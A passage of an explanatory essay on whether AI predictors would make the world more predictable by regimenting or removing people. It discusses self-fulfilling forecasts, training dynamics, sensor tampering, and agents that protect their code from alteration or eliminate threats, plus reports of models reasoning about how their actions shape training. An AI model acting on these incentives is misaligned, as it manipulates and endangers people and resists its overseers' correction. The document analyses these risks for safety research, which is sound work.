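| Each person follows a known schedule 99.9% of the time | 1.1 |
| Everyone copies one person, who chooses freely | 1 |
| The predictor need only forecast how many choose the first option | 4.4 |
| Nobody is left | 0 |

Schedules that people follow 99% of the time remove 92 of the 100 bits, so controlling people can achieve most of the gain in predictability that removing them would. The control has to be tight, since schedules that people follow 90% of the time remove only 53 bits.

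The remaining 8 bits still matter to a system that maximises its total score over a long period. If the 100 people make a choice every hour, they produce 876,000 bits a year when free and about 71,000 when they keep to their schedules 99% of the time. The system would gain by removing those remaining bits too, unless doing so lowered its score in some other way.

Making people conform would make the world nearly as predictable as removing them. If everyone copies one person, each individual choice is still as uncertain as a coin toss, but learning one reveals the rest. A predictor could also replace people with easily predicted imitations, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has guessed.

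Isolation reduces the uncertainty about what people do together, which can be much larger than the uncertainty about what each does alone. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs. If each pair has an independent, even chance of meeting on a given day, the pattern of meetings has 4,950 bits of entropy. Locking everyone up separately reduces this entropy to zero, even if people can do as they like in their rooms.

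Governments have long made people easier to track. The collection of real-life examples includes permanent surnames, which states promoted, often against local resistance, so that they could tax, conscript and count people. But a surname makes a person easier to find without necessarily making their behavior easier to predict, and states also need such records to improve people's welfare. Readers of the collection were asked for more examples of prediction systems making the world more predictable, which suggests that good ones were hard to find.

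### Changing the sensors or the questions

A predictor can also leave people alone and change what it has to predict. In the table, a headcount has less entropy than the individual choices of people who keep to a schedule 99% of the time. Covering the camera would reduce the entropy to zero.

Ring and Orseau give a reason to expect their prediction-seeking agent to tamper with its own inputs. The more complex an environment is, the more errors the agent makes while learning about it. Learning that it has a device for rewriting its inputs takes fewer errors than learning how the whole world works, so the agent will use the device first. Its designers would be left with a useless predictor, but the tampering might seem harmless to everyone else.

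An agent that seeks predictability may not be harmless if someone can switch it off or alter its code. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent then has a reason to protect its code, since an altered agent might have to face the unpredictable world again. They call its position a "cruel dilemma", because it must learn about the world to survive, and learning means making prediction errors. It is unclear how the agent would resolve this, but it could protect itself by eliminating threats, which could include people who might repair the camera.

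Hubinger and colleagues note that a model that optimises for more than its current prediction might try to get easier questions, or to influence how many it receives. Whether it would seek more or fewer questions depends on a seemingly trivial choice in the scoring. The log score is never positive, so an extra question can never raise a predictor's total log score, and a predictor that maximises this total does best if nobody is left to ask any questions. If the designers add 10 points per question, the incentive to predict honestly doesn't change, but the predictor now gains from a steady supply of easy questions and needs someone to ask them. If it maximises its average score instead, the number of questions has no direct effect.

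### Averages are already easy, if people are independent

Many forecasts concern totals and averages, which can be predictable even when individuals aren't. If 10,000 people each make an independent 50/50 choice, the share who choose the first option typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point. The question of whether that share will fall between 48% and 52% has only about 0.001 bits of entropy, so getting rid of all 10,000 people would remove almost no uncertainty.

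This objection is strong for some questions, but it assumes that people choose independently. If the correlation between any two people's choices is just 0.01, perhaps because they read the same news, the typical variation in the share rises from 0.5 to about 5 percentage points. Prices and elections can therefore be hard to forecast even though they combine the choices of millions of people.

Whether conformity helps a predictor also depends on what it has to predict. If 100 people each choose independently between two equally likely options, their choices have 100 bits of entropy. Making everyone choose alike reduces this to 1 bit, but it also makes the average much harder to predict, because everyone may go either way together. A predictor asked only about averages would score better if people chose independently, which might even mean leaving them more freedom.

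### Weather, thermostats and a single ruler

A lifeless planet can still be hard to predict. Mars has dust storms, and weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in today's conditions can grow until they determine what happens weeks later. Hubinger and colleagues themselves describe earthquakes as so random that even a very advanced predictor probably couldn't anticipate them.

This shows that an empty world has some entropy, but not that it has more than an inhabited one. The joint entropy of the weather and people's choices equals the entropy of the weather plus the uncertainty about the choices that remains once the weather is known, which can't be negative. So if the weather is the same with or without people, removing them can't make the whole task harder, though it may not make it much easier. If a predictor must forecast 10,000 bits of weather for every 100 bits of human behavior, removing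 people reduces the total by only about 1%.

However, removing people would also change the physical world, because they do a lot to keep it orderly. Suppose the temperature outside is equally likely to be any of 16 whole numbers of degrees, which is 4 bits of entropy. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees reduces the entropy of the room's temperature to almost zero. If the residents leave and the heating fails, the room's temperature follows the weather and its entropy returns to 4 bits. Similarly, the lights in a well-run city come on at dusk and the trains keep to a timetable. If everyone leaves, it may be quite hard to forecast which roof will collapse next, until all of them have collapsed.

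Some of this order creates disorder elsewhere. The thermostat keeps the room's temperature steady by burning more fuel on cold days, so much of the uncertainty about the weather becomes uncertainty about the heating bill. A predictor that must forecast both the temperature and the bill gains much less from the thermostat than one that must forecast only the temperature.

A single agent with enough power could go further and keep much of the world steady, including things that no city can control today. If the predictor knew that agent's plans, or was that agent, it might face less entropy than on a lifeless planet. A world under one ruler could therefore be the most predictable of all, and controlling people could reduce uncertainty more than removing them. Several rulers of similar strength would be harder to predict, because each would have reasons to surprise the others, as in matching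 pennies. What a single ruler would do with people depends on whether keeping them makes anything it has to forecast less certain.

### Rewards for surprise

Some ways of rewarding forecasts encourage disruption instead of stability. In another passage of Demski's story, a prediction market gives anyone who can "shake things up" a reason to do so. Traders could bet on an assassination and then carry it out, flood the streets with jelly beans, or bet against a company while ruining it.

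The incentive differs because traders profit by improving on the existing price. In a market that uses the log score, a trader who raises an event's price from 1% to 99% and then makes it happen earns 6.6 bits. Raising the price from 98% to 99% earns only 0.015 bits if the event happens. So step 4 fits a system rewarded for accuracy much better than one rewarded for beating other forecasters. A system rewarded for beating others might instead try to make the world hard for them to predict.

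### The cost of getting there

An attempt to remove people would itself be hard to predict, because they would resist and try to keep their plans secret. Suppose the people in a predictor's world produce 100 bits of entropy a day, and removing them means a year of upheaval at 1,000 bits a day. The predictor would then need about 9 years with no entropy at all to make up for that year. If it already had people on schedules that reduced their entropy to 8 bits a day, it would need about 124 years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a predictor concerned only with next month would have no reason to try, and why controlling people weakens the case for removing them. They also assume that the attempt succeeds, but a failed attempt could lead people to shut the predictor down.

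An oracle faces a further obstacle because it can act only through people who read its answers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refused to carry out plans that the model predicts will end in catastrophe, the model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that merely look good to its readers. They also point out that people may help bring about a bad outcome even when they see it coming, as when each investor sells because a crash is forecast.

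Both replies are stronger for a world that controls people than for one that removes them. A forecast that everyone will die gives people a strong reason to prove it wrong, whereas a forecast of safe streets, steady prices and regular habits might appeal to them. It could therefore be easier for an oracle to lead people into a highly regulated life than into cooperating in their own extinction.

The best-supported version of step 4 is therefore that a predictor would control people. This applies if the predictor must answer detailed questions about individuals, or about groups whose members influence each other, optimizes its score over many years, and can't easily tamper with its sensors or choose its questions. For the predictor to remove people instead, it must also be able to do so easily and reliably, and must gain enough from eliminating the little uncertainty that control would leave.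 An empty world is probably not always the easiest to predict, since a predictor asked about room temperatures or train times would do better with people around.

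## The reply that systems trained to predict do not seek a predictable world

Critics of the argument doubt that a system trained only to predict would ever choose between forecasts by comparing their scores, as the AI does when it announces a 97% chance of a bank run. If they are right, step 2 fails for such systems, and it hardly matters how predictable an empty or regimented world would be. Their best evidence comes from the details of how training works.

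### The retraction of *Predictors as Agents*

*Predictors as Agents* describes a predictor that watches an AI laboratory through a video camera and forecasts what the camera will record. The staff consult its forecasts. Suppose Bob suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him, and asks the predictor what she will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, which leads her to denounce him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. Either forecast would bring about the outcome it predicts, and the post originally concluded that the predictor would pick whichever outcome was simpler to predict.

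In the retraction, the author considers a generative model, which produces samples of what might happen. Suppose the model forecasts a denunciation 70% of the time and support 30% of the time. Each forecast makes itself come true, so the model then learns from events that are 70% denunciations and 30% support. Because its forecasts already match these events, training doesn't change the split, even if support is much easier to predict.

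This is far from maximising the score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the details of what follows a denunciation have 3 bits of entropy, and the details of what follows support have 1 bit. With a 70/30 split between denunciation and support, the model's average surprise is about 3.3 bits, of which 0.9 come from not knowing which event will happen and 2.4 from the details. If it always forecast support, its average surprise would be only 1 bit, so a system that maximised its score would forecast support every time.

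Training gives no such push. Under the log score, each denunciation pushes the 70% forecast up in proportion to 1/0.7, and each act of support pushes it down in proportion to 1/0.3. Denunciations happen 70% of the time and support 30% of the time, so the average upward push is 0.7/0.7 and the average downward push is 0.3/0.3, which cancel out. The 3 bits and the 1 bit don't appear in this calculation. The model may learn to describe denunciations better, but that doesn't push it to forecast them more or less often.

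The split can still drift by chance, because the model learns from individual events rather than averages. If developers train the forecast with the Brier score and never reduce the size of the adjustments, the split will eventually settle at one extreme or the other. It has a 70% chance of settling on denunciation, whichever event is easier to predict.

Despite the retraction, the author expects a model's learning bias to give more weight to "simpler" fixed points, and concedes that the results might look strange. Simple outcomes are often predictable too. A daily routine, for example, is both quick to describe and easy to forecast. A model could therefore favour regular outcomes without comparing any scores, but nothing in this process would make it search for the most regular one.

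### Training that holds the outcome fixed

Developers usually train predictors by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each of the model's internal settings would have changed its score on a known outcome, then adjust the settings to improve the score. If it rained after the model forecast a 60% chance of rain, a forecast of 61% would have scored slightly better. The calculation ignores any effect that a different forecast might have had on whether it rained.

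Treutlein and Hudson describe this as putting a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome, after a software instruction that treats a quantity as constant when working out how to improve a model. The stop-gradient removes the second term, the gain from moving the outcome, from the earlier formula for how the expected score changes with the forecast. The remaining term raises the forecast when the true probability is higher and lowers it when the true probability is lower. Training stops when the forecast p equals the true probability f(p) that it produces, so the forecast is not exaggerated.

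Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast p* performatively stable if it maximises S(p, f(p*)), where the true probability is held at the value that p* produced. A performatively optimal forecast instead maximises S(p, f(p)), where the true probability varies with the forecast. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f.

In the bank example, suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, learns the true chance of a run given that forecast, and publishes that number next time. If it starts at 50%, its next forecasts are 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, and it eventually settles at 10%. If it starts at 70%, it moves to 71.8% and 73.8% and eventually settles at 90%. Neither sequence reaches 97%. A forecast of exactly 60% would also be accurate, but any small error would grow, because near 60% a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by more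 than one point.

The score does not affect whether the forecaster settles at 10% or 90%. Suppose another bank has accurate forecasts at 40%, 70% and 99%, and the 70% forecast is unstable in the same way. A forecaster that starts at 50% will settle at 40%, with an expected score of −0.97 bits, even though 99% would earn it −0.08. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the fixed point such a procedure reaches depends on factors such as its starting point. This procedure is an improvement on a system that chooses the 99% forecast for its score, but it does not protect the depositors, since a forecaster that starts at 80% will still end up at 99%. Treutlein and Hudson accordingly say that these oracles could be safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point would probably be safe.

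They find similar behavior in prediction markets. If each trader has little weight, the market price ends up close to a fixed point. Unlike the trader with 100 contracts, someone with two contracts and no followers has almost nothing to gain by pushing the price.

A predictor might also sacrifice accuracy now to make later questions easier. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* considers a system that learns to fill in missing parts of a file and might start giving manipulative answers once it is placed in an interactive setting. A commenter on the post replied that a plea for help from inside the machine would be a bad guess at the missing text. The commenter argued that gradient descent would therefore discourage it, even if people's reactions made later predictions easier. This reply is convincing as long as the developers score each answer separately.

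### A predictor that does not see itself as a cause

In a post, John_Maxwell defends a "dualist" predictor, which has no special awareness of itself. Its model of the world may include a machine that makes forecasts, but it treats that machine like any other object and doesn't identify it with its own reasoning. The post suggests that machine learning systems work this way by default, looking for patterns in data about themselves as they would in any other data.

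The post contrasts this with a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, which would make the forecast false. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that will remain true after people have read it. A predictor that simply turns data into a forecast does not include this extra search. Its forecast isn't available to it until the computation is finished, and nothing makes it check whether the forecast will still be true once published.

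Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. He argued that if the data forces a predictor to model itself, the predictor will store the same information twice, once in the part that makes forecasts and once in its model of the world. A simpler model would use the same part for both, and would therefore treat the predictor in its model of the world as itself. John_Maxwell replied that a system does not automatically have knowledge of itself, just as people do not understand neuroscience merely because they have brains.

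Even if Hubinger is right, a forecaster needs more than self-knowledge to steer. It could know exactly how depositors will respond to every announcement and use this only to find one that comes true, which would be 10%, 60% or 90%. To steer, it must also rank the possible announcements by their scores, and Hubinger's point about simplicity doesn't show that it would.

Another objection, from Lukas Finnveden, is that if developers let the predictor make forecasts about the real future and train it on what happens next, models that understand their own influence will do better than those that don't. John_Maxwell answered that this is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, and that the post concerned ordinary training on a fixed dataset. Finnveden pointed out that developers might set up the kind of training he described while thinking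 it was the ordinary kind.

Gradient descent on live outcomes still treats each outcome as fixed, so it leads to fixed points without favouring the ones that score well. Finnveden also imagined a cruder method that would favour predictable outcomes. It changes the model at random, by an amount proportional to its latest error. The model would change least where its errors were usually small, so it would spend most of its time making forecasts that led to predictable events.

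A dualist predictor can also go wrong because of its beliefs about the machine in its picture of the world. A commenter called Bunthut imagined a predictor that believes the metal box on a user's desk always makes the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a century. The predictor reasons that the box will give a low number, because the user will then neglect the records and buy more paper and paperclips. Since the user will act on what the box says, the low number is correct. The predictor is itself the box, so when it reports that number, it makes its belief about the box true.

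Paperclips are an arbitrary example. A predictor that believed the box always steered people towards predictable lives would give forecasts that steered them that way, even if it had no preference of its own. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, the follow-up to the dualist post, likewise warns that belief in "superpredictors" could produce self-fulfilling prophecies. But the predictor must first acquire the belief, and dualism gives it no reason to think that the box favours predictable outcomes over others.

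### Whether a predictor would come to like predictable things

Training might also leave a system with preferences its developers never intended. In a 2023 podcast interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny imitations of them. These would meet its definition of a human but be much easier to predict than the people in its training data.

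Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who was then much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, replied that predicting is something these models do, not something they want. He argued from the example of people, whose brains seem to learn largely by predicting what they will sense next, yet who hardly ever wish for a duller view so that they can predict it better.

Pope later qualified this. Some of the brain's reward signals may depend on its own activity in ways that track how predictable a scene is. People also learn from rewards throughout their lives, and the brain sometimes misjudges what caused a reward, so someone who has had bad experiences in chaotic places may come to dislike chaos itself. Pope still thought that people rarely care much about their long-run accuracy in predicting what they see, and that this counts against the idea that a system trained to predict will value correct predictions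 for their own sake.

Another commenter replied that Pope had answered a different claim. Yudkowsky's guess was that the system would like certain easily predicted things, which it could do without caring how accurate its predictions were. The closer human comparison is that people, to some extent, like things that are easy to predict. One reader remembered being so bothered by all the conversations in a history class that they wished less was happening.

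This correction seems right, but it makes Yudkowsky's guess harder to test without making it much more likely. People's tastes come from rewards for food, company and many other things as well as from prediction, so they are weak evidence about a system that only predicts. Neither side described a training process that would produce the taste for imitations or rule it out. A system with that taste would also need some way to act on it, and gradient training on past data gives it no practice at that.

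### Four ways the incentive could return

Hudson accepts that ordinary gradient training doesn't directly reward a predictor for changing outcomes, but identifies four ways in which the incentive could return.

One is internal search. Designers might build a predictor that considers several possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, or a model might learn to do this. If the search accounts for how readers would react to each forecast, it will find the 97% forecast of a bank run, even if the developers carefully kept outcomes fixed during training. The incentive to steer would not arise if the search judged every forecast against the same estimate of what will happen.

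Selection among models can steer outcomes even if no model searches among possible forecasts. Suppose a publisher runs 100 forecasters in 100 towns, each predicting the chance of disaster at the town's bank. The forecast affects that chance, and is accurate at 40%, 70% or 99%. Half the forecasters start at 50% and settle at 40%, while the other half start at 80% and settle at 99%. Those at 40% have worse records, so the publisher replaces them with copies of the other 50. All 100 now forecast disaster at 99%, and the forecast is accurate in every town. The publisher selected the 99% forecast by comparing records, although no forecaster ever compared two forecasts.

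Developers do something similar when they train many versions of a model and keep the best, as do customers when they buy from the forecaster with the best record. Treutlein and Hudson add that a search over training methods, scored on total performance, would favour methods that exploit their influence on outcomes. Selection favours influence only if the forecasts could affect the events used for the comparison, so a developer who compares models on last year's elections selects only for accuracy.

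Hudson's third route is generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. On historical data, a system that reports its own estimate and a system that reports whatever will score best give identical answers, because no report can change the past. Training on that data therefore can't favour either system. Their answers differ only after deployment, when a system can take into account that people will act on its reports.

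This is the most serious gap in the reply, because the reply's strongest evidence concerns what training rewards, and here training rewards both systems equally. Reporting a belief is arguably simpler than working out how the world will react to each report. But a very capable model may already be good at working out such consequences for other reasons, and using that ability might take little extra machinery. Theory doesn't settle which system training would produce, though experiments can help. Designs such as Yoshua Bengio's disinterested predictor are meant to rule out the steering kind from the start.

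Finally, developers may use training methods that do not hold outcomes fixed. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, the system tries various outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. Suppose the newspaper's AI tries many announcements and records the average score for each. These averages include the effect of the depositors' reactions, so the announcement with the best average is 97%. The AI doesn't need to understand banks or know that it has any influence. Treutlein and Hudson confirm that both policy gradients and methods that learn a value for each possible forecast train a system toward the performatively optimal one.

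The reply is strongest for a model that has learned only from past text and answers without searching. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on language models after training them to predict text, and the reply weakens as they add rewards for live forecasts or select models by their record on events the models influenced. Even then, a system learns to influence events only as far as doing so improved its results in training. For example, a forecaster rewarded for predicting next week's sales figures gets no practice in reorganising a society.

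### Drift without any aim

A predictor can move the world towards an outcome even if it never compares scores and its model assumes that its forecasts have no effect. In an example Vanessa Kosoy gave in a comment on John_Maxwell's post, there are two possible outcomes, A and B. When the predictor forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1%. When it forecasts B, B always happens. The predictor estimates B's frequency, which it assumes is fixed, and forecasts B that often.

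Suppose it begins by never forecasting B, and its developers retrain it after each round on a large number of outcomes from that round. In the first round B happens 1% of the time, so in the next round the predictor forecasts B 1% of the time. B then happens in that 1% of cases and in 1% of the rest, which makes 1.99%. If f is the share of B forecasts in one round, the share in the next is

f + 0.01 × (1 − f)

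The predictor therefore forecasts A 1% less often each round. It forecasts B about 63% of the time after 100 rounds and 99% of the time after 459. In each round, it only corrects a small error in its estimate.

The speed of the drift depends heavily on how the predictor treats old data. If it weights all its data equally, each new outcome matters less than the one before. A predictor that began with 100 observations of A would still, on average, forecast A about 91% of the time after a million observations. Kosoy's proof that it eventually forecasts B all the time still holds, but this could take longer than anyone will run the system. The drift is a practical concern mainly for systems that developers keep retraining on recent data.

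The example also exposes an assumption in the retraction of *Predictors as Agents*. The 70/30 split is stable because both forecasts always come true. If Alice sometimes made peace after a forecast that she would denounce Bob, but always supported him after a forecast of support, repeated retraining would lead the system to forecast support more often. If only the forecasts of support sometimes failed, it would forecast denunciation more often. When both kinds of forecast can fail, the system settles on a mixture. For example, if forecasts of one outcome fail 1% of the time and forecasts of the other fail 0.5% of the time, it ends up forecasting the second outcome two-thirds of the time.

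So drift favours forecasts that reliably make themselves come true. This is a narrow kind of predictability, because it concerns only whether the forecast event happens, not how orderly the rest of the world is. It could still make people's lives more regular. Abram Demski, commenting on the same post, described someone who often asks the predictor what they are going to do and then tries to do it. The predictor learns which forecasts the person follows most reliably and makes those more often. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, which strengthens the pattern further. Demski argued that the person and the predictor together carry out an optimisation that neither is attempting alone.

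This is the best answer to the claim that a predictor without aims is harmless, but it supports only a mild version of the original worry. Drift follows whatever small failures happen to occur and cannot plan around resistance. It could plausibly narrow the habits of people who follow forecasts closely, but it is hard to see how it would remove people from the world unless a forecast of their removal kept coming true.

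### Models that reason about their own training

The dualist picture now looks doubtful for at least some advanced language models. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reviewed transcripts at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to prompt this reasoning, and it happened in tests that mentioned neither training nor future models.

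A model that reasons this way treats its own output as a cause of later events, which a dualist predictor would not do. But GLM-5.3's reasoning was about protecting goals that it appeared to think its developers wanted, and there was no sign that it preferred a world that was easier to forecast. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which the model had learned to think about how it would be rewarded. If so, the finding fits Hudson's warning about other training methods and provides little evidence about models that only learn to predict.

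OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including cases where the model considered how training might favour one forecast over another. These cases are closer to the comparison the argument requires, but to steer events, the model would also have to work out how each forecast would change them and choose between the forecasts on that basis.

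## The reply that avoiding surprise does not lead to an empty room

According to one theory of the brain, every living thing acts to keep its surprise low. Yet animals look for food and company rather than empty places to sit in, and people pay to ride rollercoasters. If creatures that avoid surprise live like this, an AI that avoided surprise might not seek an empty or regimented world either.

### Why animals do not sit in the dark

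The theory is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. *Waking and dreaming consciousness* describes it as the idea that living things resist a natural tendency to disorder by acting on their surroundings to minimise surprise. Surprise means the same as before, except that the model is in the animal's brain and the events are what the animal senses. A fish's model gives a very low probability to being out of water, so a stranded fish is in a surprising state and thrashes about to escape it. Animals usually can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so according to the theory they minimise free energy instead. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise, so keeping it low keeps surprise low too.

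*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses why animals that avoid surprise don't find a dark, silent room, where nothing ever changes, and stay there. Friston's answer is that surprise depends on an animal's model of the world, and most animals expect light, food and company. They would therefore find a dark room surprising even if nothing happened in it.

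Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, formally distinguish the entropy of an animal's states, H[S], from its long-term surprise given a model m, H[S|m]. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1/64 to an hour of darkness and silence, and divides the rest equally among eight familiar kinds of hour outdoors. An hour in the dark then has 6 bits of surprise, and an hour outdoors about 3. If the eight kinds of hour really are equally likely, events outdoors have 3 bits of entropy and events in the room have none, but the animal is still less surprised outdoors.

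This answer works only if the animal does not get used to the dark. Suppose its model starts with the equivalent of 64 hours of experience, one of them dark, and adds each new hour to the count. After 100 hours in the room, the model gives darkness a probability of 62%. Another hour there now has only 0.7 bits of surprise, while an hour outdoors has 4.4. To explain why the animal would leave the room, Friston has to assume that evidence can't easily change its expectations.

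### Preferences and curiosity

In a later version of the theory, an agent chooses between courses of action by their expected free energy, and lower is better. Leaving out a small correction, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, give a formula that amounts to

G = −E[log p(o | C)] − expected information gain

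Here o is what the agent will observe, and C stands for its preferences, expressed as probabilities. An agent that wants food gives food a high probability. The first part of the formula is the surprise the agent expects, measured against these preferences. The second part rewards actions that teach the agent about its present situation or about how the world works.

Suppose a mouse can stay in a dark room, where it will certainly go hungry, or visit a garden. It thinks the garden either always has food or never does, with equal probability, so one visit would give it 1 bit of information. Its preferences assign a probability of 90% to food and 10% to hunger, so food has 0.15 bits of surprise and hunger has 3.32. If the mouse stays, it learns nothing and G is 3.32. If it goes, its expected surprise is the average of 0.15 and 3.32, which is 1.74, and subtracting the 1 bit of information gives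 a G of 0.74. The mouse visits the garden because G is lower there.

The table compares this mouse with two others, before their first visit to the garden and after they have learned that it always has food.

| Preferences | First choice: stay | First choice: go | Later choice: stay | Later choice: go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food 90%, hunger 10% | 3.32 | 0.74 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| Food 50%, hunger 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
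| Food 10%, hunger 90% | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 3.32 |

Curiosity alone gets the second mouse out of the room, but once it knows the garden, it has no reason to return there. The third mouse could learn something in the garden, but it never leaves the room because it would rather be hungry. So curiosity can get an agent out of a dark room for a while, but where the agent settles depends on its preferences.

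### Whether the expectations do all the work

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) object to Friston's answer. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will, the theory could explain any behaviour. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to an old dispute in psychology. B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour. When asked why people talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, he answered that they reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that this explanation was either false or empty.

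Sun and Firestone also reject two simpler answers. One is that hunger would drive people out of the room. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who pointed out that hunger in a dark room predictably gets worse until you die. The other is that exploring now reduces surprise later. Sun and Firestone accept that it sometimes does, but doubt that this explains the appeal of poetry or rollercoasters.

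Another difficulty is that there are two ways to remove a mismatch between prediction and reality. A thirsty man who predicts that he will drink can find water, or he can stop predicting it, which may be easier. Defenders of the theory could say that some predictions are fixed, but Klein notes that people do go without water when it is unsafe, or during a religious fast or a hunger strike. Adding an exception for each case would leave the theory describing what people do without explaining it.

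Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), who support the theory, argue in *Controlled Optimism* that brains make optimistic predictions, such as expecting enough blood sugar even during a famine, and then act to make them true. Brains also hold some predictions with more confidence than others. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily outweigh those about food. Van de Cruys and colleagues say openly that goals and predictions are not essentially different, but they think the theory is still testable, because once someone has specified an animal's body, surroundings and initial expectations, the rest of its behaviour should follow.

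In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) rely instead on information gain, which they say follows from the mathematics rather than being an extra assumption. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for building testable models, for example of eye movements, and not as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) had earlier traced the paradox mainly to the belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. If models serve to guide action, an animal can keep a false but useful expectation, such as always being well fed.

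These replies may save the theory as an account of brains, but they offer little reassurance about AI, because nothing in the mathematics favours light and company over darkness. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explains that prior preferences solve the dark-room problem, and adds that a bat might be quite content in the dark. Similarly, *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* says that a creature which sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic", since it too would expect to end up where it belonged.

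Natural selection gave animals many of their expectations, and an animal content to stay in the dark without food would leave few descendants. An AI has no such history, so its designers would have to supply the expectations. They would need to describe a world that is good for people in enough detail for the AI to act on. This is the problem of specifying values, which a simple goal like accuracy had seemed to avoid. They would also have to write the description in terms of what the AI observes, because the preference term scores those observations. An AI that expected to see smiling faces could meet that expectation with contented people, frightened people or photographs.

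### An agent with nothing but its predictions

The prediction-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau described has no preferences of this kind, only a reward for correct predictions. When it rewrites its own inputs to make them predictable, it is in effect shutting itself in a dark room. The new inputs don't surprise it because it had no fixed expectation of anything else.

The agent starts with a prior probability for every possible environment. If the true environment has a prior probability of 2 to the power of −n, it carries n bits of surprise, and the agent makes roughly n errors. An agent that assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a device that can rewrite the agent's inputs needs only about 10 errors to become convinced that the device exists. Learning the details of a world with a prior probability of 2 to the power of −1,000,000 would take about a million errors.

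Ring and Orseau compared the prediction-seeking agent with others. An agent that maximises a reward signal also uses the device, but it needs to fake only the reward and can still observe everything else, which the prediction-seeking agent cannot. An agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the device alone, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. It adds that the knowledge-seeking agent's goal is too specialised to solve the problem for AI in general.

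So curiosity protects an agent from fooling itself, much as it got the mouse out of the room. But a curious agent wouldn't necessarily treat people well, since it might learn most by experimenting on them.

### Useful skills in unstable games

Ring and Orseau's agents are theoretical, but researchers have since trained agents to avoid surprise. The best known method is SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), from Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019). The dispute over step 2 does not apply to it, because reinforcement learning rewards the agent for the effects of its actions.

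At each step the agent's reward is

r = log p(s)

where s is the new state of the game and p is a model fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in that round. This is surprise with the sign reversed. In the block-stacking game Tetris, suppose one square of the board has been empty nine times out of ten. A simple model gives it a 90% chance of being empty next time, so that square contributes −0.15 bits if it is empty and −3.32 if a block fills it. In the basic version, the model starts afresh each round. The agent also sees the model's current settings, so it can plan for how its own expectations will change.

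In Tetris, blocks keep falling and pile up in new arrangements unless the player clears them. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost. It did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing, without being told the aim of the game. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. SMiRL agents controlling simulated human bodies learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff, jump forward on a treadmill, and stay on a pedestal while objects hit them. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly in all of these settings. They stacked the Tetris blocks in ever more varied patterns and sent their simulated bodies off the cliff.

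SMiRL agents can also accept surprise now to avoid it later. In a haunted house with pursuing enemies, the agent had to find doors, whose positions changed each time, to reach a safe room. It managed this only with an added bonus for visiting new places. Once it had learned the route, it accepted more surprise early in the round in return for much less later.

This is good evidence that avoiding surprise need not make an agent passive. But Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning that disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. They measured instability by adding together the changes in the game's entropy, relative to random play, that a novelty-seeking agent and a SMiRL agent each produced. In Tetris, novelty-seeking raised entropy by 1.5 and SMiRL lowered it by 11.9, for a total of −10.4. In the maze shooter Berzerk, novelty-seeking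 raised it by 17.2 and SMiRL lowered it by only 2.9, for a total of 14.3. They expected SMiRL to do well where the total is clearly negative, and poorly in most Atari games, where it isn't.

Designers may add a small reward for avoiding surprise to another goal. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulated energy-control task in which this reward, called SMiRL, worked best with a weight of about 0.12. The reward made energy use steadier, a kind of predictability most people would welcome.

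### Calm surroundings

The dark-room problem returns when nothing disturbs the agent. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put a surprise-minimising agent in a maze where nothing else moved, and it learned to stand still. Furutanpey and Dustdar found that SMiRL agents in a similar maze reached the exit about 1% of the time, even during their best stretch of training.

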